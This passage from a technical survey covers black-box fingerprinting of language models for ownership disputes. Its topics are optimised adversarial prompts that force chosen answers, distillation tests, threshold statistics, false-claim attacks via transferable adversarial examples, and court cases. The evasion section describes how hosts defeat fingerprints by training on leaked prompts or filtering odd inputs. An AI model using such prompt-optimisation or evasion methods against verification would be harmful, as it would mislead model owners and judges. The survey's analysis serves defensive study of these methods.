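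Llama-2-7b gave the chosen answer to 98% of the questions. Eight models that other developers had fine-tuned from it did so for between 18% and 58%, and eight unrelated models for at most 4%. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, the descendants ranged from 14% to 32%, and the unrelated models again reached at most 4%. Across both tests, the descendant with the fewest matches gave the chosen answer to seven of the 50 questions and the unrelated model with the most gave it to two, so the groups do not overlap but are only five questions apart.

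Plain GCG on Llama-2-7b gave similar rates for descendants, but one unrelated model matched on 16%. The restrictions on the prefix therefore mainly improved uniqueness.

*The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that ProFLingo finds more descendants than TRAP because it optimises for several templates, while TRAP uses only one. The required answer may also matter, since a descendant has to reproduce TRAP's number digit for digit.

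Mistral-7B-v0.2 matched on 70% of the questions made for v0.1, a higher rate than any true descendant, although Jin and colleagues do not count it as a descendant. They argue that this is harmless because only the original developer could train such a similar model, but an owner still could not use the test to tell which of two versions someone had taken. Fine-tuning also weakens the fingerprint, quickly at first. In their experiment, the match rate fell from 96% to 62% after 800 training examples, declined more slowly after 40,000, and reached a low of 24% within 240,000.

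### Searching over variants and system prompts

Later methods include modified versions of the source model in the search, much as image fingerprinting methods use stand-ins derived from the source model to make their inputs conferrable. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) optimises each prompt on the source model and up to two fine-tuned versions of it, under several system prompts. The search starts from a string of very improbable tokens, takes the source model's answer as the target instead of choosing one in advance, and then adjusts the string until that answer is reliable.

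The idea is that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's behaviour on common language and has little effect on its behaviour on gibberish. Tsai and colleagues prove that the probability of the answer changes little, but only for a single training step and assuming that most training examples don't consistently raise or lower it. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so the proof helps explain the idea but doesn't guarantee the result.

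When they fine-tuned four source models on five datasets, an average of 92% to 100% of the fingerprints survived. Descendants of Llama-2-7B that other people had published were harder to identify. The table gives the percentage of ten prompts that produced the stored answer in their tests.

| Model | ProFLingo | RAFP, source model only | RAFP with variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat version | 20 | 40 | 60 |
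| Chinese chat version | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Japanese version | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Spanish version | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Meditron (medicine) | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Orca-2 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Highest of five unrelated models | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The fingerprint missed most of these models entirely when the search did not include variants. When variants were included, it identified all six, though Meditron matched on only two prompts. An owner who had tested only on descendants they made themselves would have expected far more matches.

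In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried many partners for the search and got the best results from a heavily pruned version of Llama 2. A partner with nearly the same weights as the source was almost useless. Prompts produced with a partner fine-tuned on finance worked 94% of the time on that partner but only 4% on a programming model. They then combined the pruned model with two templates and compared the result with a search on the source model alone. The figures are percentages of prompts that produced the chosen answer.

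| Tested on | Source model only | With pruned model and two templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B itself | 78 | 98 |
| Vicuna (fine-tuned for chat) | 14 | 56 |
| Version trained on human preferences (DPO) | 34 | 82 |
| CodeLlama (programming) | 0 | 12 |
| Llemma (mathematics) | 2 | 4 |
| Eight merges with WizardMath | 18–58 | 52–94 |
| Llama-2-7B behind nine system prompts | 18–48 | 72–96 |
| Highest unrelated model | 2 | 8 |

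The broader search helped almost everywhere, but it also raised the average match rate for unrelated models from 0.3% to 3.5%. Llemma, a true descendant, matched on fewer prompts than the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B, so no threshold could have classified both correctly. Llemma and CodeLlama had gone through so much further training that the line between a descendant and a new model is unclear. Jin and colleagues decline to count CodeLlama as fine-tuned from Llama 2 because its developers trained it on more than 500 billion additional tokens.

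Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. The rates in the table are high partly because WizardMath is derived from Llama 2, so both of the merged models carried some of the fingerprint. Merging usually works only between related models, so the test is realistic but not especially hard.

### Reading one token at a time

Another way to cope with open-ended answers is to avoid them. The method of Hu and colleagues, LLMPrint, looks only at the first token. For each prompt, the owner picks two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and searches for a suffix after which the source model slightly prefers $a$. With $m=z_a-z_b$ for the gap between their logits, the loss is

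$$-\log\sigma(m)+\alpha\,|m|+\beta\max\Big(0,\;\log\!\!\sum_{k\neq a,b}\!e^{z_k}-z_a\Big),$$

where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The first term rewards a preference for $a$, the second keeps the preference small, and the third stops other tokens from crowding out the pair. This is close to IPGuard's design, with $\alpha$ in the role of $k$. When the third term is zero, the loss is lowest at $m=\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, that is 1.39, and the source model outputs $a$ four times as often as $b$.

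A fingerprint has 300 such prompts. If a service reports token probabilities, one query per prompt is enough. Otherwise the owner sends each prompt 100 times and estimates the probabilities from counts, for a total of 30,000 queries.

Hu and colleagues tested five source models against 463 further-trained and 230 quantized models, most of them popular downloads. From text alone, LLMPrint identified 87% to 96% of the further-trained descendants and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, depending on the source, with at most 1.5% false positives. The descendants it missed had often also lost much of their general ability. RAFP still worked well at 8 bits per weight but much less well at 4. A small preference summed over 300 prompts probably survives rounding the weights better than an exact answer of several tokens does.

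The false positive rates deserve some caution because the unrelated models for each source were all descendants of the other four sources. Hundreds of models therefore amount to only four independent ones, and a fifth unrelated family might have behaved differently.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D. Its method, TCF, picks a letter the source model almost never gives and searches for a prefix that makes the model likely to give it. A fingerprint consists of 20 such questions. TCF's average AUC over four source models was 0.986 (1.0 for three of them and 0.944 for Llama-3-8B), compared with 0.913 for ZeroPrint, 0.888 for ProFLingo and 0.793 for TRAP.

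Wu and colleagues also derive a condition under which descendants must match more often than independent models. Let $L$ be the log-odds of the chosen letter, and let $\Gamma$ be the smaller of $L$ with the prefix and $-L$ without it. Suppose descendants lose at most $\epsilon_D$ of the log-odds and independent models gain at most $\epsilon_I$. Then the condition is

$$2\,\Gamma>\epsilon_D+\epsilon_I.$$

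In the measurements, values of 2.97 and 3.98 covered 90% of cases, so $\Gamma$ has to exceed about 3.48. The source model would then have to choose the letter about 97% of the time with the prefix and 3% without it. In the tests, the Llama and Mistral source models chose it only 65% and 60% of the time, so their results are supported by experiment and not by the theorem. A stronger prefix is not a simple fix, because the strongest prefixes also worked on independent models.

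With four possible letters, accidental matches are common. For Llama-3-8B, descendants gave the chosen letter for about nine of 20 questions on average, and independent models for about six. TCF kept an AUC of 1.0 when Wu and colleagues merged a small Qwen model with another, but the other was its own instruction-tuned version. Through a commercial API, the Llama source model itself gave only 29% of the chosen letters, though the three independent models gave at most 12%.

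### Descendants and distilled students

Nearly all this evidence concerns models that started from the source model's weights. The prompts used for distillation are unlikely to include anything like an optimised string, so the student may never learn the teacher's response to it. Tsai and colleagues list distillation among the changes that could weaken or erase their fingerprint. One source model in the LLMPrint tests has "Distill" in its name, but it was the model being protected, and LLMPrint was tested on detecting its fine-tuned and quantized versions.

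Wu and colleagues ran a distillation test. They had Mistral-7B answer multiple-choice questions and trained a Llama-2-7B model on 2,472 of its answers. The Llama model's agreement with Mistral rose from 49% to 68%. Its AUC rose from 0.31 to 0.88 under TCF, stayed at 0.50 under TRAP, and fell to zero under ProFLingo.

With a single student, the AUC is the share of independent models that the student outscores, so 0.88 means it outscored seven out of eight. Its training questions were also of the same kind as those in the fingerprint. A student trained on conversations or code might have picked up much less of the teacher's behaviour on such questions. The result shows that inheritance through answers is possible, but one student is far too few to estimate how often it happens.

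Methods designed to detect distillation usually change the teacher instead. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they often put a watermark into the teacher and check whether the student has picked it up. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adjust which tokens the teacher outputs so that training on them leaves as detectable a trace as possible, with a small loss of quality. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint that the owner trains into the model and that must withstand distillation, among other changes. All of these are in effect watermarks, so they cannot help an owner if someone has already collected the model's unmarked answers.

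Public disputes over distillation have involved other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's figures on the three Chinese laboratories, for example, are counts of accounts and exchanges on its own service. They measure what users took from the teacher model, whereas a fingerprint would test what the student model had learned. What a student model outputs about its origin is even weaker evidence. Gubri and colleagues found that OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-4, probably because its training data included other models' outputs, and that a system prompt could make GPT-4 Turbo identify itself as Claude. The published tests would give little support to an accusation of distillation based on an optimised prompt.

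### Deliberate evasion

Fine-tuning and quantization damage a fingerprint only as a side effect. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied hosts who deliberately try to defeat one. Their attacks completely bypassed ten recently proposed schemes while leaving the models useful to customers. High survival rates after ordinary fine-tuning therefore don't predict whether a fingerprint will survive when a thief expects to be tested.

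A thief's chance of escaping detection depends heavily on how much they know. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, attackers who had the prompts could escape detection entirely, while those who knew only the general method almost always failed. Wu and colleagues similarly found that training on leaked prompts stopped those prompts from working, but many of the prompts that had stayed secret still worked.

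A host can also look for the prompts, which are strings of word fragments unlike normal requests. A simple filter for improbable text rejected all the standard RAFP prompts. When Tsai and colleagues made the search favour more natural text, the filter rejected only 20%, but detection of fine-tuned models fell from 100% to 80%. Wang and colleagues hid the string in the cells of a table, where odd fragments are less surprising, and most of their prompts looked about as probable as ordinary language. Neither method was tested against a host who knew about it.

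## What a matching fingerprint proves

Anyone who accuses someone of theft because of a matching fingerprint makes three claims: the suspect model agrees with the source model on the test inputs, the suspect model derives from the source model, and the accuser owns the source model. The test measures only the agreement. Cao and colleagues therefore treat a match only as grounds for further investigation, as do Yang and colleagues in an appendix to the LiteGuard paper. Yang and colleagues warn that a false accusation can lead to needless legal proceedings and damage reputations, and they suggest testing new inputs and, if necessary, bringing in a neutral third party.

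### Agreement, derivation and ownership

The easiest claim to establish is that the suspect model's answers match the stored labels. The accuser fixes the inputs, the labels and the rule for counting matches in advance, and a neutral party sends the queries and keeps the answers. Speed matters because a host can replace the model behind an API at any time.

To show that one model was derived from another, the accuser has to rule out other reasons the two might agree, such as similar training data. *Holmes* (2025) reports a false accusation by dataset inference, a method that looks for signs that a suspect model learned, directly or indirectly, from the owner's training data. Two public networks, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, were fine-tuned separately on different sets of images. Dataset inference wrongly identified one as stolen from the other, probably because both had learned similar common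 features.

If two models' fingerprints match, either model could be a copy of the other, or both could derive from a third, such as a public network that two companies fine-tuned. Dated records can help establish which model came first, and testing the public network on the same inputs can help show whether it was the source of both.

No query to the suspect model can show who owns the source model. The accuser needs training records or a dated registration to show that. A registration shows only that the accuser had the model by a certain date, and a thief could register a stolen model before its owner does. Even an owner who proves all three claims may have no case if a licence allowed the copying.

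### Three ways to set the threshold

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for a judge to set the threshold. The "independent" threshold is the highest matching rate among models the judge trained independently. The "extracted" threshold is the lowest rate among copies the judge made of the source model. The "mixed" threshold is an average over both kinds of model. For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, the three thresholds were 28%, 87% and 57.5%.

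The 28% threshold favours the accuser. Few stolen copies would score below it, but an innocent model could exceed it by resembling the source model slightly more than the judge's own models did. The 87% threshold favours the suspect, because a thief only has to alter the copy until it matches on 86% of inputs to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible in practice. Geng and colleagues also use both kinds of model to set the thresholds in IrisFP.

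The extracted threshold depends heavily on how the judge makes the copies. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the source model on its own outputs, so the copies were very similar to the original and the threshold was very high. Copies trained from scratch would usually match less often and give a lower threshold.

The number of models matters too. Suppose the judge tests $n$ independent models and the suspect is one more innocent model of the same kind. Each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest matching rate, so the chance that the suspect exceeds the independent threshold is

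$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With ten models, this chance is 9%, and reducing it to 1% takes 99 models. The same reasoning gives the chance that a new copy falls below the lowest of $n$ known copies. Neither figure applies if the suspect model is a different kind of model from the judge's.

### Why 100 inputs are not 100 independent trials

Relying on many test inputs instead of training 99 networks saves compute, but it can greatly overstate the evidence. The usual calculation estimates how likely an unrelated model is to match so often by luck, treating each input as a separate coin toss. In fact, matches on different inputs are correlated, as they were in ADV-TRA's chains.

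The five independent ImageNet32 models that Lukas and colleagues tested matched the source model on 34% to 61% of inputs, averaging about 48%. If every such model had a 48% chance of matching on each of 100 inputs, independently of the other inputs, only about one model in 180 would match on 61 or more, yet one of the five did. With 1,000 inputs, a 61% match rate would be more than eight standard deviations above the average under the same assumptions.

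Wu and colleagues suggest repeating their test with different subsets of prompts from the same pool, and they call these repetitions independent. But a model that was not derived from the source and happens to resemble it unusually closely would tend to be wrongly flagged as a copy in every repetition.

*The Shape of Ownership* requires at least 22 detections in 100 responses, a threshold based on an upper limit on the chance that a single response triggers a false detection. That limit comes from three base models, none of which triggered a false detection. This is good evidence about those three models, but little evidence of how much the rate might vary among others.

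### Screening many suspects

At a fixed false positive rate, how much a match proves depends on how many of the suspects are stolen copies. If an owner tests 100 services, five of which run stolen copies, and the test has a 5% false positive rate, the owner can expect $95\times0.05=4.75$ false flags, about as many as there are stolen copies.

In the benchmark by Godinot and colleagues, IPGuard caught 12% of copies trained on the source model's labels and SAC caught 59%. If all five stolen copies were of this kind, the results would be:

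| Share of copies caught | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.6 | 4.75 | 11% |
| 59% | 2.95 | 4.75 | 38% |

Even with the better test, most of the accused would be innocent. In general, if a share $\pi$ of suspects are guilty, the test catches a share $t$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the innocent, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

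If other evidence had already put the chance of guilt at 50%, for instance because a former employee had taken files to a competitor, a flag would be correct 71% of the time with the weaker test and 92% with the stronger one. A fingerprint is therefore much more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for searching a market.

In the screening example, 95% of flags would be correct only if the better test's false positive rate fell to about 0.16% while it still caught the same share of copies. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the owner would have to test about 1,800 independent models, far more than published experiments use, and get no false flags.

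A negative result can be just as weak as evidence. The test that catches 12% of stolen copies would miss 4.4 of the five on average. A service it didn't flag would still have a 4.6% chance of running a stolen copy, barely less than the 5% before the test.

### How a dishonest accuser could win

These calculations assume that the accuser prepared the fingerprint honestly. Liu and colleagues argue that a dishonest accuser could make a false claim look as good as a true one.

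In their account, a judge checks that the source model gives the stored labels and that the suspect model gives enough of them to pass the threshold. The judge also checks a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed record that prevents the accuser from changing the model or the test set later. It must be genuine and predate any commitment for the suspect model.

None of these checks covers how the accuser chose the inputs. An honest owner looks for inputs on which only copies match the source model, but a dishonest accuser can look for inputs on which everyone's model matches it. In both cases, the judge sees a test set on which the source and suspect models agree.

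Such inputs exist because many adversarial examples transfer between separately trained models. To make them, the accuser needs data similar to the suspect model's training data but doesn't need access to the model, which may not exist yet. An early date on the sealed record therefore doesn't prevent the fraud.

Liu and colleagues conclude that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples, which remains unsolved. They surveyed 11 watermarking schemes and five fingerprinting schemes and found that all 16 rely on checks like these. The assumption about data is the easiest to dispute, and they acknowledge that false claims may not work against models trained on rare or private data.

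### Tests of false claims

They tested the attack on four watermarking schemes, on conferrable examples and on dataset inference. In the hardest setting, the accuser's model and the innocent suspect model had different architectures and training data. Each test set had 100 images, with each pixel changed by up to 16 brightness levels.

One suspect was Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces. The accuser's model was a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. An honest run of dataset inference found no sign that Amazon had used CelebA.

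The table gives the innocent model's score in the hardest setting, with the mixed and extracted thresholds. Scores are matching rates in percent, except for dataset inference, which has its own scale from 0 to 100.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 score | Mixed | Extracted | Amazon score | Mixed | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (watermark) | 94.3 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 | 59.0 |
| EWE (watermark) | 69.3 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
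| Li (watermark) | 94.3 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| DAWN (watermark) | 69.3 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 45.0 |
| Conferrable examples | 94.3 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 68.4 | 28.5 | 36.0 |
| Dataset inference | 100 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 99.9 | 14.1 | 8.2 |

Every false claim exceeded the mixed threshold, as also happened on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Most also exceeded the extracted threshold. Li's watermark resisted false claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only because a claim has to exceed the threshold and its threshold was 100%, so honest claims would have failed too. DAWN also resisted false claims on CIFAR-10 in this setting, but not when the two models shared an architecture or training data.

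Even without an attack, dataset inference could rate an independently trained model as more like a copy than an actual copy. On CIFAR-10, its independent threshold was 90, while its extracted threshold was 72.8.

The Amazon result is striking, but the face task has only two labels, so any mistake by the service gives the label the accuser wanted. A false claim against a service with hundreds of labels would need targeted transfer, which is usually harder.

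The accuser's model can be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, a source model with 75% accuracy was enough to exceed every scheme's mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy. Preparing the false test set took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the accuser's other models.

### Safeguards against false claims

Unrelated models also match on a false test set, so the judge can detect such a set by training several independent models and running the accuser's inputs on them. If the test identifies all of these models as stolen, the judge should reject the claim. This check works because it tests innocent models on the accuser's own inputs. In the attack, by contrast, the judge had set one threshold for all claims in advance, using an honest test set.

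An accuser might get around this check by using repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave, then making inputs on which those models don't match the fingerprint. Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

The judge could instead generate the test set, which requires access to the source model. For fingerprints, this can wait until a dispute arises, so the owner only needs to register the model beforehand. Alternatively, the accuser could prove cryptographically that they followed the correct procedure. To be safe, the proof would also have to cover the training of the source model, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

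An innocent company can also protect itself with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false claim's matching rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which was still above the 29% mixed threshold for Adi's watermark. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and training a robust model takes 3 to 30 times as long.

All of this is harder without a dated record, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one. An accuser who prepares the test set after the suspect model appears can tailor the inputs to that model alone. The judge's independent models would then not match, so the judge could not tell the false claim from a genuine one.

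Later work found the same weakness in fingerprints for language models. *SELF* (2025) examines HuRef, a fingerprint calculated from a model's weights and a set of inputs. By choosing the inputs, an accuser with Llama-2-7B could make the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look highly similar to it. Access to the weights therefore doesn't prevent a false match if the accuser controls the inputs, so *SELF* proposes a fingerprint that depends only on the weights. *iSeal* (2025) adds a registration authority and a secret key, but its scheme is a watermark because the owner has to train the model to respond to the key.

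### A pattern chosen in advance

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to keep fingerprints while making false claims harder. They first extend the attack to methods that compare outputs without requiring mistakes, such as ModelDiff and SAC. Against these methods, a dishonest accuser can use unusually easy images, which every good model classifies correctly with high confidence.

For ModelDiff, the attack reduced the average distance between independent dog classifiers and the source model from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. The evidence is weaker for the other two methods. ZestOfLIME's distances fell sharply but stayed above the average for copies. SAC's distances barely changed, and for the dog classifiers they were about the same as those of copies even before the attack.

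Shao and colleagues blame the fact that any agreement between the source and suspect models counts. In their method, the owner instead registers a pattern in advance, such as a black-and-white logo of 16×16 squares, and alters a set of images until the source model's answers form the pattern. The suspect model's answers must then reproduce it.

One version, FIT-ModelDiff, uses a photograph and an altered copy of it for each of the 256 squares. It records $+1$ if the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for the two images is at least 0.92, and $-1$ otherwise. The other version, FIT-LIME, hides different patches of an image and records whether each patch makes the model more or less certain. Both versions include modified copies of the source model in the search so that the pattern carries over to derived models.

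The judge counts the squares that differ from the registered pattern and identifies the suspect as derived if fewer than 31.6% differ, which allows up to 80 errors. If each square were a fair coin toss, an unrelated model would be identified as derived by chance about once in a billion tries.

In tests with four source models, both versions recognised all 48 derived models, including extracted copies and models adapted to other tasks. Neither falsely flagged an independent model in 144 comparisons, while IPGuard did in 31% and SAC in 40%. When a dishonest accuser added independent models to the search, those models' error rates barely changed and stayed above the threshold. A thief who knew the pattern but not the images could raise a FIT-ModelDiff copy's error rate only from 4.7% to 14.9%.

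The 144 comparisons are less varied than they sound because, for each source model, the "independent" models were all derived from the other three source models. Only one of those three was trained on the same classes, so the experiment contains few realistic competitors.

The coin-toss calculation is also unreliable. When services returned only labels, independent models had an average error rate of 36.9% with FIT-ModelDiff, not 50%. At that rate, an independent model would pass about 3.5% of the time even if the squares were independent of one another. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore doesn't apply in this setting, although Shao and colleagues observed no false alarms here either.

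False ownership claims are expected to be difficult under FIT-ModelDiff because targeted adversarial examples transfer less often than untargeted ones. But each square of its pattern records only whether the output moved far enough, not where it moved. That is closer to untargeted transfer, which strong attacks achieve very often, so the method needs testing against such attacks. A registry should also assign the pattern at random, because an unaltered photograph always gives $+1$ and a pattern made almost entirely of $+1$ would match nearly any model.

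Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally proved that their method resists false claims, and that the trusted registry it relies on does not yet exist. They also don't know whether the method would work for models with random outputs, such as image generators.

### Standards and courts

Standards bodies have begun to specify how to test fingerprints, but not how much a match proves. *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), from the international standards organisation MPAI, describes a test in which testers modify a set of networks by pruning, fine-tuning, distillation and other means, then count the false positives and false negatives. The engineering standards body IEEE (2026) adopted the specification's first version in March 2026 and published it in June as IEEE 3309-2026.

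The specification defines a fingerprint as data extracted from a network's weights, which excludes most methods that only query the suspect model. It sets no threshold for deciding that one network derives from another. The networks under test are modified versions of ones whose fingerprints are already on file, so the procedure can show whether a method confuses two registered networks, but not how often it would flag a competitor's unregistered network as a copy. The procedure also doesn't address dishonest accusers.

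No published court ruling seems to have tested a fingerprint based only on queries. In a Chinese case about a copied model, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, accused the company Yiruike of using Douyin's model in its B612 app. Douyin had trained the model to turn photos and videos of people into animated characters. The case relied on a direct comparison of the two models' internals.

According to The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court found Douyin's and Yiruike's models largely identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers. Yiruike submitted no evidence of substantial differences. On March 31, 2025, the court upheld the ruling against Yiruike under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, but held that copyright law did not protect Douyin's model. The court also considered Douyin's investment in the model, which supported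 the company's right to bring the claim.

Chinese courts have since highlighted this kind of protection. In September 2025, the Supreme People's Court included a case about AI model weights in its list of typical unfair competition cases, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). In April 2026, officials at a court news conference presented a ruling protecting a model's structure and parameters as one of ten notable cases, according to China Daily.

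Nearly identical weights are much stronger evidence of copying than matching answers, because separately trained networks end up with different weights. A fingerprint match might help an owner persuade a court to order a comparison of the two models' weights. That comparison would work for a fine-tuned or pruned copy, but not for a copy trained from scratch on the source model's answers, which has its own weights. In that case, the owner would need other evidence, such as records of the queries used to make the copy.
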